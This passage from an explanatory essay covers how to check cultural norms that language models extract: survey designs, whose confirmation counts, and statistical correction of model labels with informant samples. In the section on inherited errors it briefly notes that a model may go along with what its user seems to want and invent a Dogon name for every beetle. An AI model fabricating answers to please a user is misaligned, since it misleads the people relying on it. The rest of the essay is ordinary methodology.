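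About 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only about 63% of the others did. Nearly three quarters guessed too low. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session, and then every man chose between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 23% of the men who hadn't heard the true figure chose the service, compared with about 32% of those who had.

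In follow-up calls three to five months later, the researchers asked about the wives. About 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the other wives. The wives of informed men were also more likely to have interviewed for one. The difference in how many worked outside the home was small and could have been due to chance.

The researchers chose at random who heard the true figure, so the experiment is good evidence that mistaken beliefs about other men affected the participants' behavior. It doesn't show that those beliefs were the main obstacle, since about two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Agreeing that women should be "allowed" to work is also a weaker commitment than wanting one's own wife to work. The participants were young married men in one city, so the results may not apply to other groups, such as older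 men.

The average guess of 63% is still a majority, so an ethnographer who asked these men only whether most others approved could have heard "yes" from many of them and missed the error. The researchers found the misjudgment because they asked for a number and could compare it with the private answers.

A norm is still real under pluralistic ignorance, because people act on what they believe others expect, even when that belief is false. An informant who says "people here expect it" may therefore describe the norm correctly but be wrong about what people privately think. This matters because such a norm can collapse once people learn each other's real views.

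### Questions that separate practice, belief and expectation

Researchers can detect this error by asking separately about people's behaviour, their own beliefs and their beliefs about others. They can also reward careful answers to the last kind of question. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced one way to do this. Participants read about an action and rate it on a scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn extra money if they give the most common rating in the group, so each person has a reason to report what others will probably say. Participants are also spared embarrassment, because their answers don't reveal their own opinions.

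The method measures a shared standard, including any mistakes in it. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that the others disapprove of something, they can all earn the bonus by rating it inappropriate. The result would be correct as a measure of what people expect but misleading as a measure of what they think. Bursztyn and colleagues instead paid people for guessing how many others had privately agreed. That question has a factual answer, so it can expose the mistake.

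Both methods are useful for the Indian host. The questions below are for 30 adults from one neighbourhood, who write their answers on anonymous slips.

| What the question measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Own behaviour | "Think of the last three guests who said no when you offered food. How many of them did you offer it to again?" |
| Others' behaviour | "Think of the last three times you refused food in someone's home. How many of the hosts offered again?" |
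| Own belief | "In your own opinion, ought a host to offer again after a guest says no?" |
| Belief about others' opinions | "How many of the 30 people here answered yes to the last question? The closest guess wins a prize." |
| Shared standard | "A guest says no to food and the host doesn't offer again. Is this very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate? You win a prize if you choose the most common answer." |
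| Dependence on others | "If most hosts here stopped offering again, would you stop too?" |

The pattern of answers is more informative than any single answer. These invented results, each for a group of 30, show how the same practice could have different explanations.

| Usually offer again | Think a host ought to | Average guess of how many think so | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25 | 24 | A norm that people support |
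| 26 | 9 | 23 | A norm that persists because people overestimate the support for it |
| 26 | 9 | 8 | A custom that people keep for their own reasons |
| 8 | 25 | 24 | An ideal that hosts often fail to meet |

Asking people whether their behaviour depends on others helps to tell a custom from a norm, but the question is hypothetical, and people predict their own behaviour badly. Rewarding informants for matching each other's answers has limits too, because they may settle on a cliché, especially if the group mixes people from Gujarat and Kerala who have little in common except the national stereotype. An outsider who knew the stereotype could then earn the reward. The participants should therefore all come from the community the norm is supposed to describe.

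### Respectable answers and what observation adds

People sometimes misreport even simple facts when one answer is more respectable. A comparison of survey answers with official records after the 1976 American presidential election found that 217 of 736 people who had neither registered nor voted said they had voted, while only 27 of 1,417 voters said they hadn't. Asking more people wouldn't remove this error, because most of the mistakes favour the respectable answer.

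People can also state a harsher rule than they follow. Between 1930 and 1932, Richard LaPiere drove across the United States with a Chinese couple. All 184 restaurants they visited served them, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. LaPiere later asked the same businesses by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% of those that replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who served the couple, and a polite couple accompanied by a white professor wasn't a typical case. Even so, a norm extracted from the letters alone would have badly misdescribed how these businesses treated the couple.

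Among the Dogon, the desire to seem respectable limits what people will discuss. Van Beek found that their best-kept secrets were family quarrels and suspicions of witchcraft, which they considered shameful to mention even among themselves. Bouju reported the same concern with appearing united. An interviewer who asked how villagers settle disputes might hear only that they live in harmony. Someone who stayed for years could see which villagers had stopped speaking to each other, and might eventually hear why.

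Long observation also catches habits that people don't notice in themselves. The linguist Nancy Dorian had done extensive fieldwork among Scottish Gaelic speakers before she gave them a questionnaire. People who said they "always" or "usually" spoke Gaelic with their spouses or children were greatly exaggerating. Yet she had heard some people discuss local affairs in Gaelic who claimed they never did. Answers about people overstated the use of Gaelic and answers about topics understated it, so no single correction would have fixed both.

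An observer of Indian households could count how often hosts repeat an offer after a refusal, but the exceptions would be more revealing. If a host accepts an electrician's first refusal and nobody reacts, but does the same with an aunt and she complains for a week, the observer learns whom the norm covers and what happens when someone breaks it. Few interviewees would mention the electrician, because they may never have thought of him as a guest.

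Observation can also produce errors, since a foreign ethnographer is an unusual guest and may receive more offers than a neighbour would. Anthropologists commonly believe that living in a community reduces such errors and helps them choose reliable informants. Bernard and colleagues thought this might well be true but noted that nobody had established how much it helps.

For this reason, ethnographers use triangulation, comparing kinds of evidence that are likely to be wrong in different ways. Private slips reduce embarrassment but still depend on memory. Observation doesn't depend on the informant's memory but may change people's behaviour. Household records, such as how much tea a family buys, are hard to distort for a visitor's benefit but don't show who drank it. If all three suggest that hosts usually repeat an offer, the conclusion is much safer than if three relatives say so. If they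 disagree, the researcher can ask why, as Harris did when farmers' statements about their calves conflicted with the death rates.

### Which of these errors would a language model inherit?

A language model learns mainly from what people have written, so it should inherit errors that many writers make in the same direction. Random lapses of memory matter less because they partly cancel out across thousands of accounts, as when one person forgets a second offer and another invents one. This may be one reason why GPT-4.5 estimated average American ratings of everyday behaviour so well in the study by Strimling and colleagues. Like the colloquium regulars, it is a better guide to the typical case than to a particular one.

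When informants tend to make their views sound more respectable than they are, their errors don't cancel out. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) used models to extract advice on 3,023 social dilemmas from a popular Danish radio programme in which panels of guests discuss listeners' problems. They warn that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air, so the answers may show what is acceptable to say in public without fully capturing Danish norms. Anonymous forums might reveal more private views, but their users don't represent any country's population.

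A model could also reproduce pluralistic ignorance. If most men in a community support women working but few say so in public, a model trained on public statements will probably underestimate that support, just as the men do. Prompting the model for private answers might not help, because its training data contains few of them. That data might include the Saudi experiment, but nobody has run such an experiment for most norms.

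Published ethnography can also pass on an informant's or ethnographer's error. *Dieu d'eau* appeared in more than twenty languages, and the story of the Dogon and Sirius spread through popular books about visitors from space. *Haunting Griaule* (Van Beek, 2004) describes a French tourist who came to Sanga in 2003 to find a cave painting of Sirius and the planets that she had seen in a book. Van Beek told her it didn't exist. A model trained on the same books could repeat the story, and a self-check that drew on them could fail to catch the error.

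Some errors come from the interview itself and are less likely to reach a model through ordinary text, because people writing forum posts about dinner aren't trying to please an anthropologist. But a model can make similar errors if it goes along with what its user seems to want. If asked for the Dogon name of every beetle, it may well give one for each, whether or not the name exists.

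## Who has standing to confirm a norm?

When informants disagree about a norm, a researcher has to decide whose answers count. A person has standing if they are entitled to confirm or reject a claim about a community's norms. People can have standing because they know the norm, because they have authority to speak for the community or rule on its norms, or because what others say about the norm affects them. The consensus model estimates how well each person knows the group's answers, so it addresses only the first of these grounds.

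Knowledge of a practice, authority over it and being affected by claims about it can each give someone standing, but often not the same person. For example, a model might extract the claim that hosts in India offer food again after a guest declines. A cook who has worked in a Delhi household for thirty years may have seen more visits than most hosts, so she has standing through knowledge, although nobody chose her to speak for India. Hardly anyone has authority over second offers in general, but a priest may rule on what guests can eat at a religious ceremony. A student of Indian descent in Leicester who has never been to India has neither knowledge of hosts in Delhi nor authority over them. But if her classmates read in a chatbot's answer that Indians refuse food only out of politeness, they may keep pressing food on her after she has said no. The claim affects her, so she has good reason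 to object if it is wrong or too broad.

Each ground for standing also justifies something different. A knowledgeable person's "yes" is evidence that the claim is true. Someone with authority can decide whether outsiders may write a rule down, and can also settle what the rule is if the community accepts that someone may do so. People who are affected have a right to be heard, but being affected doesn't make their account more accurate.

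### Whom do researchers accept as judges?

Researchers who check machine output about cultures have set very different requirements for their judges. In *IKTRACE*, a recent study of this kind, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) used language models and other software to find references to Indigenous knowledge in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. The table compares their judges with those in five studies of norms and cultural errors.

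| Study | Who could judge | Who was missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| NormSage (Fung and colleagues) | Crowd workers fluent in the language of the conversation, with "basic familiarity" with both cultures when comparing two | People who don't do online piecework; nobody had to have lived in the culture |
| *VideoNorms* | Three people per country who grew up with one language, had always lived there and called themselves monocultural | Anyone over 29, people without degrees, bilingual minorities, emigrants |
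| *JuICE* | Native speakers who also knew English and had spent at least half their lives in the country | People without English, anyone over 44 outside the United States, Bangladeshi women |
| ScopeBench (Liang and colleagues) | Researchers familiar with the culture | People outside research, and probably the poor and less educated |
| Stories from five African communities (Ochieng and colleagues) | People who identified with the community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language | Anyone over 44, Hausa and AmaXhosa men, members who no longer speak the language |
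| *IKTRACE* (Azin and colleagues) | Researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities | The communities themselves, until a later phase |

All six rules select judges mainly for what they know. None requires a judge to have authority from the community, and the people a claim affects take part only if they meet the rules' conditions.

The rules for NormSage and *VideoNorms* favor different judges. Someone who grew up between China and the United States, as some of NormSage's workers did, would be ideal for comparing the two countries' norms but would probably be excluded from *VideoNorms* for being multicultural. A monocultural judge is less likely to mix up two sets of norms but may not notice what is distinctive about their own. The *VideoNorms* rule also excludes the many Chinese people who grew up speaking Cantonese, Uyghur or another language besides Mandarin, although the norms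 are labeled "Chinese".

Age matters because some norms govern how generations treat each other. The Chinese clips in *VideoNorms* include a family sitcom, but everyone who judged them was between 25 and 29. Eight of the ten Koreans who worked on *JuICE* were under 25. The stories in the African study were about living with type 2 diabetes, which is most common among older people, but none of the 19 judges was older than 44. Ochieng and colleagues say views may also vary with gender, religion, class and region, and between urban and rural areas.

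A unanimity requirement, such as the one in *JuICE*, protects the collection from one person's mistakes, but it can also exclude people a second time by letting a member of the majority veto something that only a minority would notice. One error that stayed in the collection was an Indonesian text that used a word for Islamic study as if it meant religious activity in general. If a Christian had flagged this and a Muslim reviewer had thought it trivial, the error would have been dropped from the collection.

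Liang and colleagues describe their judges of country-specific norms as having "native-level familiarity" in one place and "demonstrated familiarity", a much weaker condition, in another. The judges saw a norm with its source and a proposed label, universal or culturally specific, and said whether the label was reasonable. This is a narrower task than confirming the norm, since someone could approve "specific" for a custom that hardly anyone follows. The form for people who contributed norms did ask whether they belonged to the country's "mainstream cultural group" or identified mainly with an ethnic or regional subculture. That question is useful because the finished collection assigns 388 norms to Indonesia, which has hundreds of ethnic groups.

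#### Experts who stand in for a community

The *IKTRACE* judges were the furthest from the people concerned. One expert with close ties to Indigenous partners reviewed a fifth of the names and terms that one program had extracted, and accepted 94.87% of them. Two professors and a PhD student then divided 105 longer passages among themselves. They judged that the software had put 65% in the right category and that 78% would be useful to communities. Each passage had only one judge, so these results can't show whether the experts would have agreed.

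Experts who have worked with a community for years can probably tell whether a passage is about hunting or about health. But whether the passage would be useful to the community depends on what the community wants. Azin and colleagues treat the expert review as preparation and plan for community members to check the results in the next phase.

Their project gave Inuit partners more influence at an earlier stage. The categories came out of a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay in January 2024 and almost two years of further discussion, in which Inuit participants defined terms in their own way. Norm collections usually involve members of the culture later and give them less influence. For example, *VideoNorms* adapted its categories, such as apology and admiration, from an existing list, and members of the culture mainly corrected what the model had written under them. Members can then reject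 a bad sentence, but it is harder for them to object that the categories themselves make no sense.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin defines a "descriptive representative" as someone similarly situated, in at least one respect, to the people they speak for, according to the Clayman Institute's *Philosophy professor critically reflects on (non)descriptive representation*. Almost anyone could qualify by that standard, so the resemblance matters only if it bears on the norm in question. A graduate in Jakarta, for example, shares a nationality with a Papuan farmer but may know less about the farmer's norms than an anthropologist who has lived nearby for ten years.

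### Does a true claim need the right person to confirm it?

A sceptic could object that standing is irrelevant to whether a norm exists. If hosts in Gujarat repeat their offers, a sentence saying so is true whether a Gujarati or an outsider confirms it. Rejecting a claim because of who made it is a fallacy, and outsiders have sometimes been right when insiders were wrong. Marvin Harris, for instance, used figures on calf deaths to reveal a practice that the farmers denied.

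Standpoint theory offers a partial answer. It came out of Marxism and the women's liberation movement, according to Jacobin's interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022). Táíwò, a philosopher, defends the theory but criticises how people apply it. In the abstract for a talk at CEPPA (2020), a research centre at the University of St Andrews, he summarises it as three claims: knowledge depends on social position, marginalised people have an advantage in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research should reflect this.

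None of these claims makes truth depend on who is speaking. A domestic worker has to learn how her employers expect her to treat their guests, while they don't need to know how she treats her own. She may therefore notice rules that they follow without thinking. This gives her no advantage in judging how many households in the state follow the same rules, and the statistician may well know more about that.

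#### Speaking for other people

Even someone who knows a community well may hesitate to speak for it. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever legitimate to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand and value what they hear, and that privileged people who speak for others often strengthen the hierarchy that silenced those people. But she rejects the conclusion that everyone should speak only for themselves, because staying silent can leave an injustice in place and nobody can describe their own life without saying something about other people's.

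Alcoff instead asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it and think about its likely effects. Those effects are easy to overlook in a norm collection. The sentence "parents in this community hit children who answer back" would do little harm in an ethnography that explained who disapproves. In software for social workers, the same sentence could lead them to suspect some parents unjustly, or to excuse others who are abusing a child.

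Alcoff's question assumes that the speaker can tell which people are "others". The anthropologist Kirin Narayan questioned this in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993). Narayan, who has an Indian father and a German-American mother, grew up in Bombay and trained in the United States. She did fieldwork in the town where her father had grown up and in the Himalayan foothills. Other academics might call her a native anthropologist in both places, but her education, class and foreign connections set her apart from many of the people she studied. She argued that such differences can matter more than a shared nationality and that their importance changes with the situation, so anthropologists should describe their actual relations with people instead of sorting themselves into natives and outsiders.

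Narayan's argument helps explain why eligibility rules can give odd results. Under the half-a-lifetime rule in *JuICE*, a 20-year-old who left Bangladesh at ten would qualify, despite never having hosted anyone there as an adult, while a 60-year-old who left at 29 would not. The younger person may know more about how children behave at the table, and the older one about how a married couple received guests in the 1990s. Researchers would do better to record when and where each person lived and then decide which questions each can answer.

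#### Deferring to whoever is in the room

Many people try to respect standing by deferring to any member of the group who happens to be present. *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (Táíwò, 2020) opens with a journalist who offered Táíwò her notes for a story she had given up on because she had no idea what it is like to be Black. Táíwò, a Black professor at Georgetown University, appreciated her motive but flinched, because being Black didn't mean he had lived through what the story was about.

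His main argument is that deference gives more influence to the members of a group who already had the most. People whom injustice harms most are more likely than others to be in prison, out of work or without internet access, according to Cooper Union's announcement of one of his lectures, *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022). They are rarely present when academics and activists ask for the views of the marginalised. The same selection happens when researchers recruit through universities and online platforms. An annotator from Dhaka with a laptop, good English and free afternoons knows a great deal about some parts of Bangladeshi life, but a researcher who relies on her to represent the whole country will learn little about the rest.

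An informant may not want to speak for her community either. Wendy Salkin gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom others treat as speaking for all Black people (*Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences). Townsend and Lupin (2021) point out that people can be cast as spokespersons even when neither they nor the group accept this, and that protesting doesn't always help. Ochieng and colleagues' title "culture representative" carries some of this risk, although they state that their 19 participants don't represent every view in their communities.

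Táíwò prefers working with people towards a result over deferring to them. His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents could see that something was wrong with it, but they needed scientists to test it for lead. Treating their testimony as beyond question would have shown respect but wouldn't have produced that evidence. For norms, the equivalent is to let insiders direct the inquiry while still counting how often hosts repeat their offers.

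A claim's truth doesn't depend on who confirms it, but researchers can't compare a claim with the truth directly. They have only evidence, and a confirmation from someone who couldn't have noticed the error is poor evidence. Unlike the death of a calf, a norm also depends on what members of a community expect of each other. Members can therefore change a norm together, although no single member's objection settles whether a claim about it is true.

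### When institutions had to decide

Courts and governments often have to settle disputes about standing that researchers can leave open. In the early 1990s developers planned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, near the mouth of the Murray River in South Australia. A group of Ngarrindjeri women objected that the area was sacred to women for reasons they couldn't reveal to men. In 1994 the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, banned the bridge for 25 years. The women's account had reached his office in sealed envelopes, and he did not read it because he was a man. Other Ngarrindjeri women then said publicly that they had never heard of such knowledge.

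The state government set up a Royal Commission, which concluded in December 1995 that the secret knowledge was a fabrication intended to stop the bridge. Most of the women who had claimed the knowledge refused to give evidence because they objected to an inquiry into their beliefs. Justice John von Doussa considered the matter again in 2001, when the developers sued Tickner and others in the Federal Court for their losses. He heard from women on both sides and was not satisfied that anyone had fabricated the knowledge, but the bridge had already opened by then.

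The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The developers had to prove their case and failed, which is different from a finding that the knowledge was genuine. The judge also had testimony that the commission lacked. But both inquiries faced the same central difficulty, because women outside a small circle would be unaware of the knowledge whether it was secret or invented.

If one older woman in ten held the knowledge, ten older women chosen at random would all honestly deny having heard of it about 35% of the time. If 80% of people know an ordinary norm, the chance that ten people chosen at random have all never heard of it is about one in ten million. Denials that would refute a claim about hospitality are therefore only weak evidence against a claim about restricted knowledge. This also makes such claims hard to disprove, which was a problem for people whose money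 depended on the answer.

#### A community that changed its own rule

A legal dispute in South Africa concerned who could change a norm. A chief of the Valoyi people in Limpopo died in 1968 without a son. By custom his daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana, couldn't succeed him, so his brother did. In 1996 and 1997 the Valoyi royal family and other traditional authorities resolved that the position should pass to Shilubana, since the country's new constitution guaranteed equality between men and women. When the brother died in 2001, his son, Sidwell Nwamitwa, claimed the position under the old rule, and two courts agreed with him.

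The Constitutional Court overruled them in *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008). It held that courts must consider a community's past practice but also respect its right to develop its own law, and that the Valoyi authorities had validly developed theirs. A model given the history of Valoyi chiefs would have extracted the norm that only men inherit. That norm fairly described the past, and many elders could have confirmed it from their own knowledge, but it was no longer the law.

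This kind of authority has limits. The royal family could change the rule of succession because the community had institutions for deciding who becomes chief. If it had announced that guests must accept the first offer of food, and everyone had carried on as before, the social norm would have stayed the same. An official decision also doesn't show that everyone approves, since some Valoyi supported Nwamitwa.

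#### Communities that write their own law

Namibia asked its communities to state their customary law themselves. Under an act passed in 2000, traditional authorities must ascertain the law of their community after consulting its members. Legal scholars at the University of Namibia, led by Manfred Hinz, helped communities write statements of their laws, many in their own languages with an English translation. The university project published these in three volumes of *Customary Law Ascertained* between 2010 and 2016. In earlier projects elsewhere in Africa, lawyers had usually questioned panels of elders and written down the rules in the lawyers' own terms.

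The Namibian approach resembles asking informants to state a norm before they see a machine's version. The communities decided what to include, and their unwritten law remains in force, so a gap in the text doesn't mean there is no rule. However, traditional leaders are often older men, and a woman or a young person might have described the same rules differently. Many of the texts also concentrate on offences and compensation, so they are good evidence of what the authorities enforce but contain much less about everyday manners, which no authority oversees.

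### Norms that outsiders may not record

Authority over a norm can also include deciding whether it is written down. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to set out what Indigenous peoples can expect from those who hold data about them. Under these principles, communities should benefit from the use of their data and have the power to govern it. People who work with the data should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first throughout. First Nations in Canada had already developed similar principles, called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

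Azin and colleagues describe Indigenous communities as rights holders with the authority to make decisions, not merely as stakeholders whom a project should consult. As rights holders, communities can object to a norm even when it is accurate. The Māori radio station Te Hiku Media, for example, turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for the use of its language data. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project demanded that an AI repository delete data taken without permission.

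In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), the anthropologist Audra Simpson, a Kahnawà:ke Mohawk, describes how people she interviewed about membership of their own community stopped short of saying things that both they and she knew. She chose not to press them or publish what they left unsaid. An annotation form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" would force such people to confirm the norm, lie about it or abandon the task. The form needs another option, such as "this should not be recorded".

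A public entry that reads "elders declined to confirm that women perform this ceremony at the river" reveals what the elders wanted to keep private. The researcher has to remove that sentence and can report only how many items the community withheld.

*IKTRACE* uses only published documents, which Azin and colleagues describe as a deliberate way to leave out sacred and undocumented knowledge. Published documents can still contain sacred knowledge, because earlier researchers didn't always have permission to publish it. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men won an injunction in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford, which described secret ceremonies that people had shown him in confidence decades before. A language model trained on old ethnographies could reproduce this kind of material, and a self-check would have no basis for flagging it.

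A right to refuse can conflict with the interests of people inside the community. Suppose a widow wants others to know about a custom that lets her husband's relatives take her house, and the village leaders say the matter is private. The leaders may have authority over ceremonial secrets, but this custom affects the widow far more than it affects them. A researcher who accepts their refusal without hearing from her has sided with them. She is entitled to describe what happened to her, although the researcher may still need to hide where she lives.

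### How to report a norm that members contest

Most studies remove disagreement before they publish a final collection. The *VideoNorms* benchmark contains 542 of the original 1,011 items, mostly those on which the annotators agreed, although the team also planned to release every annotation for people studying the disagreements. Liang and colleagues published each judge's vote on the norms they kept and flagged the 85 on which the judges had split. Ochieng and colleagues devoted one of each community's three focus groups to stories that members had scored differently. Participants explained their answers and could change or keep them.

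Those reasons matter because members can contest a norm in at least two ways. Some deny that people expect it, while others accept that people do but think they shouldn't. Imagine that a researcher asks 40 adults in Pune whether a host should offer food a second time. Eighteen of the 20 who are over 50 say yes, compared with nine of the 20 who are under 30. A majority vote would approve the norm by 27 to 13 and hide the difference between generations. But when the researcher asks whether most people around them expect a second offer, 19 of the older group and 17 of the younger group say yes. Nearly everyone agrees that the norm exists, but the two groups differ on whether it is a good one.

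The published entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | In two neighbourhoods of Pune, most people expect a host to offer food again after a guest declines |
| Informants | 20 adults over 50 and 20 under 30, all resident for at least ten years, interviewed in 2026 |
| Say that others expect it | 19 of 20 older people, 17 of 20 younger people |
| Think that hosts ought to do it | 18 of 20 older people, 9 of 20 younger people |
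| Reasons for dissent | Several younger people said that repeated offers put pressure on guests who are dieting |
| Authority | Nobody rules on ordinary visits; priests and family elders decide about ritual meals |
| People not yet asked | Domestic workers, and recent arrivals from other states |
| Permission | All 40 agreed to publication; they withheld nothing |

If the two groups had disagreed about whether anyone expects a second offer, the researcher would have needed to write two narrower norms instead of one. The researcher should also look closely at a small number of dissenters before treating them as mistaken. Four people out of 40 who reject a norm may have misunderstood the question, but if all four are Muslims, they may be accurately describing a different norm.

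Some disputes will remain unresolved, as the one over Hindmarsh Island did for years. The entry should then state which members assert the norm, which deny it and how each group could know, as long as the people who hold the knowledge agree to make this much public. A chatbot that draws on the collection can then tell a visitor that people disagree. Every entry should also give the date of its interviews, because the community may have changed its rule since then.

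## How can a few informants check thousands of norms?

Establishing one norm for the Pune entry would take 40 interviews. NormSage stored more than 20,500 norms, so nobody could have interviewed people about most of them. Even a quick comparison of norms took a worker one or two minutes, and Fung and colleagues paid ten workers $15 an hour to make each comparison.

### The price of asking about every norm

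The table below estimates the cost of having the same ten people check the whole collection at $15 an hour, for three assumed lengths of questioning. Consensus analysis also requires about ten informants if they are moderately knowledgeable.

| What each person does | Minutes per norm | All 20,500 norms | Only the 1,250 culture-specific norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the machine's sentence | 1.5 | 5,125 hours, $77,000 | 313 hours, $4,700 |
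| States the norm first, then compares | 5 | 17,083 hours, $256,000 | 1,042 hours, $15,600 |
| Gives a full interview | 20 | 68,333 hours, $1.03 million | 4,167 hours, $62,500 |

These sums leave out interviewers, translators and recruiters. Hiring a firm to find and manage the informants can raise the hourly cost. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values, paid local firms about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. At $28.50 an hour, the quickest review of all 20,500 norms would cost about $146,000.

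The last column of the table shows the easiest way to reduce the informants' work. A norm such as "listen to others" hardly needs ten informants from every culture, so a builder could start with the norms that name a culture. Someone would still have to check that the other norms are general.

Large reviews keep each question short or ask about few situations. For *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark of images that show people following or breaking norms, 212 annotators from 16 countries reviewed 8,456 pairs of images. Three annotators judged each pair, so each person judged about 120 pairs on average. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used 41 translated questionnaires over ten months and collected a median of 54 ratings per situation in each society. It covered only 150 situations,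 and on average 70% of a society's participants were students.

### Correcting the model's labels with a sample

A builder who can't afford a full review can ask informants about a random sample and use their answers to correct the model's labels on the whole collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this. If a label is 1 for a correct norm and 0 for an incorrect one, then:

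estimate = model's average over all norms + average of (informants' label − model's label) over the sample

The second average measures how much the model overrates or underrates norms, and adding it removes that bias. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and showed that it works without any assumption about how the model makes its predictions.

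Suppose a collection has 20,000 norms and the model calls 95% of them correct. Informants check 400 chosen at random and call 78% correct, while the model calls 95% of the same 400 correct. The informants' rate is 17 percentage points lower, so the estimate for the whole collection is 95 − 17, or 78%.

In this case the estimate equals the informants' own figure. The model's judgments change the estimate when the sample is unrepresentative. If the model had called only 93% of the sample correct and the informants 77%, the sample would probably have contained a larger share of bad norms than the whole collection. The estimate would then be 95 + (77 − 93), or 79%, slightly above the informants' figure.

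How useful this adjustment is depends on how well the model's labels track the informants' labels. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is:

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ 400 + variance of the model's labels ÷ 20,000)

Suppose the model and the informants disagree on 19% of the 400 sampled norms, with the model approving 72 that the informants rejected and rejecting four that they approved. The variance of the differences is 0.19 − 0.17², or 0.1611, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The standard error is therefore 0.0201. Using only the informants' 400 answers gives 0.0207, so labelling 20,000 norms by machine barely improves the precision of the estimate.

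The table compares this generous model with one that follows the community closely.

| | Generous model | Close model |
|---|---|---|
| Norms the model calls correct | 95% | 80% |
| Norms informants call correct | 78% | 78% |
| Disagreement on the sample | 19% | 4% |
| Standard error from informants alone | 0.0207 | 0.0207 |
| Standard error with the model's labels | 0.0201 | 0.0103 |
| 95% confidence interval | 74–82% | 76–80% |
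| Norms informants would have to check for the same precision without the model | 424 | 1,604 |

The close model makes 400 informant checks as informative as 1,604. The generous model saves only 24 checks, although it agrees with informants 81% of the time, because it approves nearly everything and so hardly distinguishes sound norms from misreadings.

A builder can get slightly more from a weak model by giving its labels less weight, as Angelopoulos (2023) proposes in *PPI++*. A weight of zero would ignore the model. The best weight for the generous model is about 0.6, which makes the 400 checks as informative as about 445.

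#### How good does the model have to be?

With the best weight, the gain depends on the squared correlation between the model's labels and the informants' labels, written ρ². Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula for n checked items out of N:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In Arawjo's simulations, the gain became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, and the model wasn't worth using below 0.2. The generous model's ρ² is 0.10 and the close model's is 0.78.

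Labelling more norms by machine can't make up for a low correlation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that the number of human reviews needed is always at least 1 − ρ² times the number needed without a model, where ρ is the correlation. A builder with the generous model would still need more than 1,430 informant checks to match the precision of 1,600 checks done without a model.

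Self-checks have especially limited prospects. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. A self-check is close to this case because the same model often writes and judges the norms. Dorner and colleagues found larger savings in their experiments only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

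The correction is necessary even when the agreement score is high. Suppose a builder wants to know whether British norms are less accurate than Indian ones, and the model slightly overrates the Indian norms. With enough norms, this small bias will look like a real difference. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference about 37% of the time, when the accepted rate was 5%.

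#### What the correction takes for granted

The method requires a random sample of norms. If informants choose which norms to answer, they may skip the confusing ones, and the model's bias on the norms they answer won't match its bias on the whole collection. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, also warn against using the same data to improve a model and to correct it. A builder who rewrites the prompt until the model matches informants on the 400 norms will underestimate how often the model is wrong about the other 19,600.

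The formula also assumes that informants' answers are correct. If polite informants approve most misreadings, as in the earlier example, the estimate will be too high and the confidence interval will not reflect the error. The standard error also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of norms, not from the choice of informants. If the same ten graduates judge all 400 norms, they would probably give a similar result for another 400, but ten farmers might give a different one. Using more informants, with each judging fewer norms, reduces this risk without adding to the total hours.

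Finally, people have to agree reasonably well on what counts as correct. Arawjo advises against the method when human judges don't reach substantial agreement. A builder can use the method to estimate how many norms most informants recognise, but shouldn't force a disputed norm into a single yes or no just to fit the formula.

### Finding the wrong norms

An estimate of 78% means that about 4,400 of the 20,000 norms are wrong, but it doesn't identify them. Informants found 88 of these in the sample, so roughly 4,300 others remain among the norms nobody checked. The estimate can help a builder decide whether to release the collection, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know how to behave at a dinner.

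Deleting everything the model rejects would help a little. In the worked case, the generous model rejects 1,000 norms, of which about 800 are wrong. Deleting all 1,000 would leave 19,000 norms, 19% of them still wrong. To do better, the builder has to choose which of the remaining norms informants should check.

Choosing norms at random is inefficient, since informants would approve about four in five of those they read. One alternative is to send them the norms on which the model is least certain, such as those that barely passed a threshold. This catches low-confidence errors but misses those the model makes with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes such errors in hate-speech classifiers trained on labels from language models. The classifiers were more than 90% confident in 11–39% of their mistakes, depending on the classifier and the source of its labels.

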